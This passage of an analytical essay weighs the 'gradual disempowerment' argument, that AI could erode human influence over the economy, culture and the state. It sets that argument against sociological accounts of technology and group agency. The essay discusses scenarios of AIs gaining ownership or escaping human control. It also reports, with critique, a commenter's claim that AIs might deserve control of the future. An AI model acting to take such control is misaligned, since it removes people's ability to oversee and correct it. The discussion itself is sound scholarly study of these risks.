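The two kinds overlap, since a strike is deliberate but works only if the employer needs the strikers. But an unemployed citizen's vote counts as much as an engineer's, provided that officials carry out the result. Votes could therefore keep their power after human work is no longer needed, so the paper has to give a separate reason for thinking they would lose it.

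Being needed may also protect people less than the argument requires. The Egyptian kings Mumford describes needed their hauling gangs but still controlled them with torture. An institution that needs people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but it has to offer them good terms only if they can refuse, leave or organise. Clerks restrain a minister only to the extent that they fall short of Weber's ideal of the obedient official. The paper acknowledges that states have committed genocide even while relying on people, but claims that this reliance set a limit, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

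### Who works and who buys

Kulveit and colleagues infer from two American figures that the economy is mainly a system of people producing things for other people. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of gross domestic product, and labour's share of it has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she has money to spend because someone will pay for her work.

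The figures support this, though they don't show that the economy serves everyone equally. A customer who spends ten times as much has ten times the weight in the 70 per cent. A century of mechanisation also did not reduce labour's share, which suggests that AI might not reduce it either. The paper's answer is that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, while people moved into more complex work. With a calculator, someone still had to decide what to calculate. AI could take over that decision too, and then there may be no more complex job to move into. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, labour's share falls towards zero in every standard model of automation and growth if automation goes far enough, though some commentators dispute the argument.

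This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Training an accountant takes years, but a firm can copy a program for the price of the computing. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for staff, while software carries few such costs. A student who thinks software will soon do the accounts trains for something else, and the resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to buy the software. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss of control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

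### A national income of 100

Suppose a country has 100 people and a national income of 100. They all work for the same wage, and labour's share is 60, so each earns 0.6 in wages. The other 40 goes to the owners of capital. AI then takes over most of the work, and labour's share falls to 10 while national income stays the same. Each person now earns 0.1 in wages, and the owners of capital receive 90. The effect on people's total incomes depends on who owns the capital.

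| Total income per person | Labour's share 60 | Labour's share 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Five people own all the capital: each owner | 8.6 | 18.1 |
| Five people own all the capital: each of the other 95 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| All 100 people own equal amounts | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Whether people lose spending power depends entirely on how ownership is distributed. If five people in a hundred own everything, the other 95 go from 57 per cent of national income to 9.5 per cent, and firms have much less reason to make what those 95 want. If everyone owns an equal share, nobody's income changes and firms keep the same customers.

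The loss of bargaining power is the same in both cases, because a general strike that once withdrew work employers valued at 60 now withdraws work they value at 10. Labour's share is only a rough guide to bargaining power, since a few technicians might still be able to shut down the power grid. But a fall to 10 would suggest that most workers had become easy to replace. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that labour's share might even rise if production still depended on scarce human work. The 100 equal owners would be as rich as before, but they would live on dividends and rely on courts and police to enforce their claims.

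In both cases people still receive all 100 units, so neither shows humanity as a whole losing out. Humanity would lose out only if some of the income went to AIs or to companies with no human owners, or if the owners lost control of how their money is used.

The United States is much closer to the case with five owners than to the equal one. Trammell uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. If everyone's wealth were held as shares in a single fund that owned everything, the coefficient for income would rise to around 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100 per cent. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell expects the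 actual result to be worse, because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in houses, which would gain little from automation. He thinks a steeply progressive global tax on capital is essentially the only remedy.

### Richer but weaker

Suppose instead that AI raises national income from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Total wages rise from 60 to 100, so each worker earns 1 rather than 0.6 and can probably live better. But workers without capital now receive a smaller share of the economy's income and have less effect on what it produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, and warn that the growth could hide the shift in power.

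In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer reliably meet their basic needs. Suppose food, housing and energy used to cost each person 0.4, but companies building data centres have bid up land and power until the same things cost 1.2. A worker who earns 1 can't afford them, even though the economy is ten times larger and entertainment might be almost free. The paper compares these people to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend for food and shelter on a system they neither understand nor influence.

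### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas and practices that compete to spread and that have so far needed human hosts. A recipe or a way of settling quarrels spreads partly because it helps the people who adopt it. Harmful ideas spread too, but a doctrine that required all its followers to stop eating would die with them. If AI systems came to write, select and pass on most of what people read, such a doctrine could keep spreading after its followers died.

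The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies would then adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. This is good evidence that a pattern can pass from one model to another. But people spread Sydney because it fascinated them, and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress it, so human interest and deliberate control still mattered.

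A culture can also flourish while it loses influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than their predecessors, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. The paper suggests that human culture as a whole could be in a similar position one day.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, accepts the point about human hosts but doubts the conclusion. It argues that if people still have most of the money, they decide which culture sells. People harmed by AI content will visibly do badly, and others will imitate those who are thriving. This is reassuring only if people's tastes are independent of what they watch and read, but as the paper observes, culture also shapes what people want, so its suppliers influence demand.

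### A state that can manage without its citizens

Rulers have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would lose less by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that depend on oil revenue as a partial precedent.

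The police and the army also restrain a government, because it can't treat the groups it recruits from too badly and individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government using automated weapons would not face such refusals, and automated surveillance might let it break up a protest before it began. Law could also become harder to use. If AI drafts and interprets the statutes, citizens may need AI to find out what they are allowed to do.

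Elections could continue throughout. In the paper's scenario, politicians still make the formal decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. This is the paper's main argument that votes would lose their power, and it's weaker than the one about soldiers, because ministers already depend on expert officials, whom a parliament can check, as Weber hoped. According to the paper, people probably couldn't check AI in this way without using more AI, but that is a problem only if the AI is unreliable or serves someone else.

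### How one loss leads to another

The three systems might correct one another, as when a state regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can travel by the same routes. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both public policy and public attitudes.

A correction can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose parliament taxes AI companies and pays everyone an allowance, which restores the spending power the 95 people lost. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If a later government cut the allowance, they would have no work to withhold in protest. Parliament might respond by giving voters more direct control, but the result would then depend more on what voters believe, and AI companies may supply much of what they read.

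The links between the systems can work in people's favour too. A state that still answers to voters can tax companies and limit their lobbying before they become too powerful. The argument therefore needs a constant pressure against people, and the paper identifies competition as that pressure, because companies and countries that refuse to automate may fall behind. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out collective action and conflict.

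### Why replacing people would not complete the machine

Kulveit and colleagues agree with much of the case that institutions run themselves. They think institutions are already partly autonomous, because people who follow local incentives can produce a result that nobody chose, and competition removes those who resist.

They nevertheless disagree with the completion claim, which treats the clerks in the tax office as stand-ins for software. In the paper's account, institutions served people because they needed clerks, soldiers and shoppers, and an institution without that need would behave differently. Institutions have long been under pressure to save money on staff, but none has yet been able to operate without bargaining with any staff at all.

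### Whether owners would stay in charge

Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owning capital would not protect people who no longer earn wages, using the landed aristocracy as an example. Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Factories were a new kind of capital, and most of the growth went to new firms that landowners couldn't easily buy into. Landlords knew how much rent a farm could pay but not how much a factory on the same land would earn, so industrialists kept much of the gain. Even owners who invest in the right company have little control over its managers.

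Beren also argues that small losses accumulate. If the original owners lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they hold 0.99ⁿ of the economy after *n* rounds, which is about half after 69. He thinks incumbents keep less than half of new value. If they lost half their share each round, they would have about 3 per cent after five rounds, though they could still get richer in absolute terms if the economy grew fast enough.

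This calculation assumes that people recover none of the share they lose. Suppose the newcomers are AIs, and a tax returns 5 per cent of their share to people in each round. People's share then settles at five-sixths of the economy, where the 1 per cent of their own share that they lose equals the 5 per cent of the AIs' share that they recover. So the outcome depends on whether people can still collect the tax.

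It is also unclear why AIs would own anything. Aristocrats lost out to other people, who could legally own factories. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AIs receive no wages, all income goes to whoever owns the capital, and the owners are human. Competition gives an investor a reason to let an AI manage her money unsupervised, but no reason to give it the money. Beren himself sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AIs, and expects them to come from mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy.

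The notes therefore predict that a small group of people will end up with most of the power. Their author guesses that a world where everyone loses power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The economic argument seems to support this, since even the table's worst case leaves five of the 100 people very rich, though that would hardly help the other 95. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that a permanent ruling caste would make gradual catastrophes more likely, because the powerful would have less reason to care about anyone else.

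Defenders of the paper can reply that formal power sometimes stops giving its holder real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money. This is a useful warning to anyone who expects to control an AI economy as a shareholder. However, Parliament won much of its power by force and had a king beheaded in 1649, so British history is poor evidence that rulers lose control without noticing.

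Transfers also may not compensate people for lost political influence. A standard theorem in economics holds that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) shows that this can fail when people have rights that no quantity of goods could compensate them for losing. If a citizen regards her say over the law as such a right, an allowance that replaces her wages won't make up for losing that say. This applies only to people who value their influence this way, and the result doesn't show how many do.

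### Whether loyal AIs would protect people

People might keep their influence if each had an AI that understood the new economy and argued for their interests. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their proposals. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and says that leaders with truthful AI advisers would foresee their loss of power and prevent it.

Good advice may not keep rivals from an outcome neither wants. In Runciman's nuclear standoff, an honest adviser in each capital might recommend automating the launch whether or not the other side does. Both countries would then automate, even if both would prefer to keep human officers in command. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors says that even fully loyal AI representatives might not solve such problems. He is not certain, and thinks it depends on whether collective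 action becomes easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. The critical notes offer a more hopeful view, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements.

An AI can also serve an organisation faithfully while the organisation harms people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user's wish for friendship becomes an engagement score in the software, a count of daily users in the company and quarterly revenue in the market. It concludes that we have to align institutions at the same time as AI. This is particularly difficult for governments. If a government's AI obeys the president personally, he gains more power than a republic should give him. If the AI serves the office instead, presidents may end up approving whatever it prepares.

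*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a follow-up on how people use language models, adds that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AIs. If these teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still appear to be doing it.

Some critics also deny that handing over decisions is bad. The critical notes argue that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI might give them more of what they want. A reader commenting on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that AIs might deserve control of the future just as our children do. If AI governs well for people, they lose influence but still get what they want, at least while the arrangement lasts, whereas they may have neither if AIs inherit the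 future in their own right.

### Whether states could act in time

A gradual loss should leave time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have capable AI to help them. If the loss threatened everyone, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that governments could take now, such as human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AIs may own and progressive taxes on AI revenue. But they expect these to be mostly stopgaps. Each measure reduces profits, so companies will look for ways around it, and a country that acts alone may lose ground to less cautious ones. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) identifies short-sighted policy as part of how people gradually lose power.

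Governments would also need to recognise the loss when it happens. The paper suggests tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of legislation. None of these measures shows whether a minister who uses AI has gained a better tool or lost control of her department. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within military AI.

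*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Automating a country's army would weaken its citizens, but by this standard it would not permanently disempower them as long as they could still vote the government out and make its successor recruit soldiers again.

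## The case that people and interests run the institutions

In the gradual disempowerment scenario, people lose influence over institutions without anyone intending it. Many historians and sociologists distrust such explanations. When they hear that a technology or an institution developed on its own, they look for the people who wanted that outcome and for others who wanted a different one and lost. Much of their evidence comes from the history of machines, where Ellul's claim that the efficient method prevails without anyone choosing it should be strongest.

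### How the bicycle got its tyres

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, set out the approach now called the *social construction of technology*. They took from the sociology of science the rule that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. A sociologist who follows this rule can't say that physicists accepted X-rays because X-rays exist and rejected N-rays, a supposed radiation announced in 1903, because N-rays don't. Applied to technology, the rule means that a sociologist can't explain a machine's success just by saying that it worked, and must also ask who thought it worked and for what purpose.

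Their best-known example is the bicycle. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists some of the groups that had opinions about the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s: producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. Some young men valued it for sport and showing off, while other riders wanted a safe way to travel. Pinch and Bijker call this *interpretative flexibility*, meaning that different groups see the same object as different machines.

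The air-filled tyre shows how such a disagreement can end. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of teaching notes, its inventor Dunlop saw it as the best way to reduce vibration. Few people liked it at first, because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration. They accepted it when it turned out to be faster. The argument then stopped, which Pinch and Bijker call *closure*, and after 1898 people took air tyres and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

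The tyre really was faster, as a follower of Ellul could point out, and discussion could not have made a slow tyre win races. But speed settled the matter only because an influential group of riders cared about it. The tax office's choice between quick and slow processing likewise depended on what people decided to count.

The bicycle is less useful for thinking about power, because none of these riders could give the others orders. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a review of the approach, finds that researchers who use the approach have written little about structural influences, such as those that organisational sociology and political economy study. A factory is a better place to look for such influences.

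### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The historian David Noble (2011) studied such a case, the automation of machine tools, in *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984. Machine tools cut metal into parts. After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to make one machine produce many different parts automatically. With *record-playback*, a machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them. With *numerical control*, a programmer in an office used a drawing of the part to write out every movement as an instruction.

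Noble compares record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance, and numerical control to the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards. Both methods reduced the need for skilled workers. One manager at General Electric described record-playback as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists". But a firm that used record-playback still needed a machinist for each new part, while numerical control let the firm give that job to the office.

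Noble doubts the obvious explanation for numerical control's success, that it was better. This "Darwinian" view, as he calls it, assumes that engineers reject unsound ideas, businessmen reject unprofitable ones, and the market removes any businessman who chooses badly. Noble thinks all three checks are unreliable, because engineers have enthusiasms of their own, managers present their preferences as calculations of cost, and a rich enough customer can sustain an expensive design. Here the customer was the US Air Force, which wanted aircraft parts too complex for a machinist to cut by hand. *Social Choice in Machine Design*, a set of notes on an earlier essay by Noble, puts military spending on developing numerical control at $62 million.

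### What Noble's evidence was

Noble also argues that managers wanted to take control of production from machinists. He begins with General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, where engineers demonstrated record-playback in 1947. It was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, about as good as comparable machines on the market. A year earlier, fifteen thousand union members had gone on strike at the plant and won a rise of eighteen and a half cents an hour. The executive Lemuel Boulware reportedly told managers afterwards that employees had come to believe they were "in the driver's seat", and that this attitude had to be reversed.

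Noble asked the engineers what had happened to their invention, record-playback. Earl Troup told him that it left the machinist in control of the machine's speed, the number of cuts and the output. Orrin Livingston recalled that managers preferred numerical control because you could write down what you wanted without having to "get your hands dirty, or argue".

Studies of factories that bought numerical control also support this view. In 1969 Earl Lundgren reported that managers at all seven firms he studied in the American Midwest meant to move as much planning as they could from the shop floor to the office. At the Torrin Company in Connecticut, supervisors told interviewers that machinists couldn't understand the programming language. When the interviewers pointed out that machinists were already reading the tapes to catch the programmers' errors, the supervisors admitted, "We don't want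 people on the floor making programs." In Britain, a union consultant found in 1968 that machinists had kept control of the work, and their old pay, only where firms used record-playback or another manual method. However, he had found only six record-playback machines.

### How others have disputed it

Noble's own account includes reasons for dropping record-playback that have nothing to do with control. The early system copied any error in the pattern it followed and added more during recording and playback. It needed about two hundred electronic tubes, which made factory managers nervous. General Electric offered it only to companies that built machine tools, so the small workshops that might have wanted it never heard of it. Lowell Holmes, who led the project, said thirty years later that "no one wanted it".

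Noble answers that more money would have fixed most of these faults, and that over 90 per cent of metalworking was within a machinist's abilities. He may be right, but General Electric never finished the system, so nobody can compare the two methods at their best. He also had to rely on old memories more than he wanted, because the relevant Air Force records had been destroyed before he started.

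Reviewers disagreed sharply about David Noble's book. According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, Carroll Pursell predicted it would be a classic, while the labour historian David Brody attacked it in *Science*. Brody thought the military and corporations wanted different things, and that Noble's dogmatism harmed a thesis Brody himself shared. Merritt Roe Smith praised the research but complained that Noble neglected chronology and economic explanations. Brody's point about the military and corporations weakens the idea of a single plan, but two groups that want the same machine for different reasons are still pursuing their interests.

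There was also a dispute about how numerical control affected machinists' skill. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the field, claimed that about 90 per cent of these machines were in small workshops. He said an experienced machinist usually ran the machine there and now planned the cutting as well, which is "the opposite of deskilling". The journalist James Fallows replied that a 1983 survey had found 60 per cent of the machines in plants with more than a hundred employees, though he also thought Noble had overstated the harm to skill. If Kuttner was right about small workshops and Noble about aircraft plants, the same technology had opposite effects depending on who did the programming. That would support Noble's claim that people choose how to use machines, but weaken his claim about what they usually choose.

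*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, a later economics working paper, adds the economic side that Smith found missing. It finds that industries more exposed to computerised tools between 1970 and 2010 raised their productivity and employed fewer production workers, so managers had good financial reasons to automate. The paper compares these tools with older ones, though, so we can't tell whether record-playback would have done as well. It also finds that union members were shielded from the job losses, which suggests that organised workers could influence how automation affected them.

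Someone who thinks firms run themselves could accept nearly all of this. If managers in company after company wanted the same thing, the position of manager explains the result better than any individual does. This is a good reply to anyone who blames a few individuals. It works less well against Noble, because he writes about groups with conflicting interests, and the result did vary with the strength of the group opposing the managers.

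### Scenarios without opponents

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a similar objection to forecasts about AI. His August 2026 paper discusses gradual disempowerment and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. Jedlička welcomes their attention to politics and culture, but thinks they are still technologically deterministic because, in both, technology drives most of what happens and people mostly put up with it.

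Jedlička's main complaint is that the two scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback loops. Suppose the tax office replaces some of its clerks with software. Their union shrinks, which makes the rest easier to replace. But the dismissals might also anger voters, who could elect a parliament that requires a human official to approve every tax bill the office sends. This second loop would slow the replacement of clerks.

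Jedlička then describes what could produce such loops. People act on their interpretation of events, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their savings and bring it down. They also organise, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12 and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. He expects people to mobilise for AI as well as against it, because those whose jobs depend on AI companies may form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend them. Some people may also grow attached to AI companions, while others resent them as a threat to their freedom.

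Countries may also take different paths. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections could soften job losses, while China's Communist Party has tighter control over how companies deploy AI. Early decisions can be hard to undo. Britain settled a dispute over railway track width by an Act of Parliament in 1846, and he expects some present choices about AI to last in the same way. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

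Screenwriters can strike only because studios need scripts, so earlier revolts are a poor guide to what would happen if AI ended that need. Jedlička himself says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

### The social singularity

Jedlička's most original idea helps with this difficulty. He thinks society could be transformed before the technological singularity, not after it as most writers expect. He defines a *social singularity* as a break in social life caused by the expectation that the technological one is near. For example, if voters became convinced that office work would disappear within five years, they might strike, change the government and restrict AI before any program could do most office jobs.

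The reaction counts only if it is strong enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI. A protest or a delayed law would not be enough. The reaction could also make the original prediction false, if people who believe in the technological singularity manage to prevent it. The conflict would then happen while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers, so people would have more power than they would later.

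It is much less clear how likely this is. Jedlička gives no probability and concedes that he has no systematic way to turn his mechanisms into scenarios. He allows that a failed uprising could strengthen those already in power, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any break. A social singularity could also speed up AI, for instance if governments raced to build it first. Because so many outcomes are possible, the idea is more useful as a warning about what forecasts leave out than as a forecast.

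### Lepore's artificial state

The Harvard historian Jill Lepore is more concerned with automation that already exists. *The Artificial State* (Lepore, 2024), an essay in *The New Yorker*, opens with a machine that stood in for Senator Jacob Javits at a Republican convention in 1962. It gave out slips of paper with his views on Cuba's missiles, medical care for the elderly and more than a hundred other subjects. The *Chicago Tribune* called Javits the first "fully automated" senator, though presumably a person had written the machine's answers.

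Her definition of the *artificial state*, quoted in Engineering Ethics Blog's *How Artificial Is the Artificial State?* (2024), is a digital infrastructure "used by political strategists and private corporations" to organise and automate political discourse. Unlike Hobbes's artificial man, it is a tool that particular people use for their own purposes, such as winning an election or selling advertising, and we could in principle identify them. The post complains that it is hard to tell what ideal of politics she is comparing it with.

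According to a Business Standard review (2026), Lepore's later book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, defines the artificial state as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations". Machines rule in this definition, whereas in her essay people used them. The new definition could be true even if the corporations had lost control of their machines, so the essay better states the view that people are in charge. The review adds that, in her account, the trouble isn't just a conspiracy of technology billionaires.

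Even the essay's definition doesn't refute all of the opposing case. If one party's strategists send each voter a tailored message, their rivals may feel they have to do the same, and both may end up with a kind of politics that neither wanted. We can name everyone involved without finding anyone who chose the overall result.

### Whether talk of machines excuses those in command

Noble objects to technological determinism on political as well as historical grounds. He writes that it "absolves people of responsibility" for changing society and ties them to the plans of those in command. Workers who believe automation can take only one form won't bargain over who writes the programs.

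In one example from his book, the president of a machine-tool company said in 1960 that under automatic control "the production pace is set by the machine, not by the operator". But the chief engineer of another such company explained that the job had to run at the speeds "set by the planning department". The president made the pace sound like a property of the equipment, but the engineer's explanation shows that people in an office had decided it.

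This is a good reason to be suspicious when someone in authority says that a machine made the decision. But such a claim can be convenient for the powerful and still be true. The best-known writers on the social machine weren't trying to protect anyone in command. Marx and Mumford were attacking the people who profited from it, and Noble thanks both Mumford and Winner in his acknowledgements. Blaming individuals can also be an excuse, as when a company dismisses one executive after a scandal but keeps the rules that produced it.

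### When nobody at the desk can change the decision

In *The unaccountability machine*, the economist Dan Davies (2024) replies to those who insist that someone must be in charge. He asks why institutions produce results that everyone involved says they don't want. Part of his answer is the *accountability sink*, an arrangement in which a rule book or standard procedure determines a decision, so that people can't trace a mistake to its source. For instance, when an airline overbooks a flight, the passengers with the fewest frequent-flyer miles have to get off. They can complain to the attendant, but the attendant didn't make the policy and can't change it. In Today in the Markets' account of the example, even the chief executive can say that it is company policy.

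An accountability sink stops information as well as blame. If someone cuts the wire between a thermostat's sensor and its switch, the room can keep getting colder while the setting stays at 20 degrees. An airline has a similar problem if its passengers can complain only to powerless staff. Someone may have the authority to change the policy, but she won't hear why she should. Davies draws on Stafford Beer, who argued in the 1950s that organisations can take decisions distinct from their members' intentions. In a New Books Network interview about *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies says that such a system isn't conscious and has no incentives, but does have "consistent patterns of response".

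Someone chooses the arrangement itself in some cases but not in others. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* describes a hotel guest whose room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but no room, because a distant manager has cut the cleaning staff. Suppose the cut saves 120,000 euros a year, and clerks hand out ten 20-euro vouchers a day, which costs 73,000 euros a year. The accounts show a gain of 47,000 euros. If each of those guests also waits an hour, they lose 3,650 hours a year, which the accounts don't record. The manager chose the cut but may never have thought about where complaints would go. She could still find out, and if she then changed nothing, she would be choosing to keep the arrangement.

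A rule can have results nobody chose even when no distant manager imposed it. *Accountability Sinks*, from 250bpm, gives the example of a couple who agree to wash the dishes in alternate weeks. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up because it isn't the other's turn. The couple chose the rule but didn't intend this result, and they can easily change the rule because they live together.

In a large organisation, the people who suffer from a rule and the people who can change it may never meet. To find out whether a company set up its rule book to avoid blame, an investigator could check who wrote it, whether they were warned about the results, and what they did next. If executives kept a rule after repeated warnings because it saved them money or embarrassment, Noble's kind of explanation fits. If no one had the authority to change the rule alone, as with the forty-year tax code, Davies's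 account fits better. The remedy would then be to give somebody that authority and make sure complaints reach them.

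## Whether institutions have aims of their own

If airline staff apply a rule whose results nobody in the company wanted, that doesn't show that the company itself wanted them. It isn't obvious that a company can want anything. Runciman left the same question open for states, and Shalizi avoided it by giving markets a "drive" instead of a purpose. One way to make progress is to look for organisations that reach and act on judgements most of their members reject.

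### Three judges who contradict themselves

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) begins with a case from legal theory. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if there was a valid contract (p) and he did something that such a contract forbids (q). Suppose the judges think as follows.

| | Valid contract (p) | Forbidden act (q) | Liable (p and q) |
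|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority view is not, because it accepts p and q separately but rejects them together. If the judges vote only on liability, they find the defendant not liable. If they vote on p and q and infer the verdict from the results, they find him liable, although two of the three think he isn't. The *discursive dilemma* is that a group sometimes can't both follow its majority on every question and keep its views consistent.

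A group can even adopt a plan that all its members oppose. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electric shocks. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. The first doubts that the guard works, the second doubts that the danger is serious and the third can't afford the loss, so all three oppose the plan. Yet each condition has the support of two employees, so if they vote on the conditions separately and stick to the results, they will give up the pay rise and buy the guard.

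Groups can also run into this problem over time. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, most of its members vote against cutting other spending. Unless the party borrows, it has to overrule the September majority or go back on an earlier promise.

### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit prove that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They assume that every member has an opinion on each question, never accepts a claim along with its denial, and accepts whatever follows from his other opinions. They then ask for a procedure that gives the group a set of opinions just as orderly, and that meets three conditions:

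- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for any combination of orderly opinions the members might hold.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which opinions.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

No procedure can do this. The table shows why for three members. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". By anonymity it doesn't matter which two, so by systematicity the court must treat all three claims alike. If two supporters are enough, the court accepts p, q and "not both", which is a contradiction. If two are not enough, it rejects all three. But a court that rejects "not both" must accept "both", and therefore p, which it has rejected.

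Real groups avoid contradictions by giving up at least one of the requirements. They can drop anonymity and let a chairman or a board settle the matter. They can drop systematicity, as the employees do when they vote on the conditions and deduce the rest. They can also leave some questions undecided. With three questions, a rule that accepts only claims with more than two-thirds support never produces a contradiction. But a court of three would then have to be unanimous, so the judges in the table would decide nothing.

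A group's majority opinions may also be consistent because of who its members happen to be. If the members can be lined up so that, on every claim, all the supporters stand on one side of all the opponents, the majority will always agree with the member in the middle, at least when the number of members is odd. That member's opinions are consistent, so the group's will be too. Discussion might bring members closer to such a pattern, but an organisation that has to act every week can't rely on it.

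### From consistent views to agents

The theorem is about judgements, so concluding that some organisations are agents takes a further step. An organisation with a lasting purpose has to act on its judgements, and if those judgements conflict, it will defeat its own plans. It therefore needs some way to overrule the majority of its members on particular questions. Once it does this, its views still depend on theirs, but you can't work out its view on a question by asking the members about that question.

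List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if we can't explain how something behaves without ascribing goals to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking it really has goals. Economists explain firms this way, and international relations scholars modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List thinks a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human.

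This argument is weaker than the theorem, because a model can be useful without being indispensable. It is simpler to say that a firm maximises profit than to keep track of its managers. But when Noble studied why firms chose one kind of automatic machine tool over another, he learned a great deal from what the managers wanted. List's argument applies only where an explanation like Noble's leaves something out.

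### The people who work the procedure

An individualist, who thinks only people have aims, can accept the theorem and still deny that the group is an extra agent alongside its members. The three employees chose to vote on the conditions, they cast the votes, and one of them has to cancel the pay rise. Anyone who knew the votes and the rule could calculate the result without mentioning the group.

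List grants that a group can't act unless some of its members act, and that what it does depends on what they do. But he denies that this makes the group's actions theirs. In his view, members are responsible for what a group does only if they knowingly and willingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. A clerk who typed the order for the guard helped bring about the purchase, but she didn't decide on it. List would hold the founders who chose the procedure responsible for its design, but not for every decision it later produces.

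The reply works against anyone who says that "the company wants" is just shorthand for "the managers want", because in the pay case no one wanted the result. It works less well against an individualist who says only that people and their rules explain everything the company does, because List agrees that the group's views depend entirely on its members and how they are organised. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about which description is more useful. For anyone worried about a machine out of control, it matters more that the three employees could drop their voting rule tomorrow. As List and Pettit point out, shareholders can also revolt against directors, though this is much harder.

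A different individualist approach starts from how people learn to act together. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who used experiments to study how individuals come to synchronise their intentions. Such experiments can explain cooperation without any group mind, but they don't settle the dispute, because List already accepts that people can cooperate without forming a group agent. In a strike, for instance, he says the agents are still the individual workers.

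### Companies and AI systems

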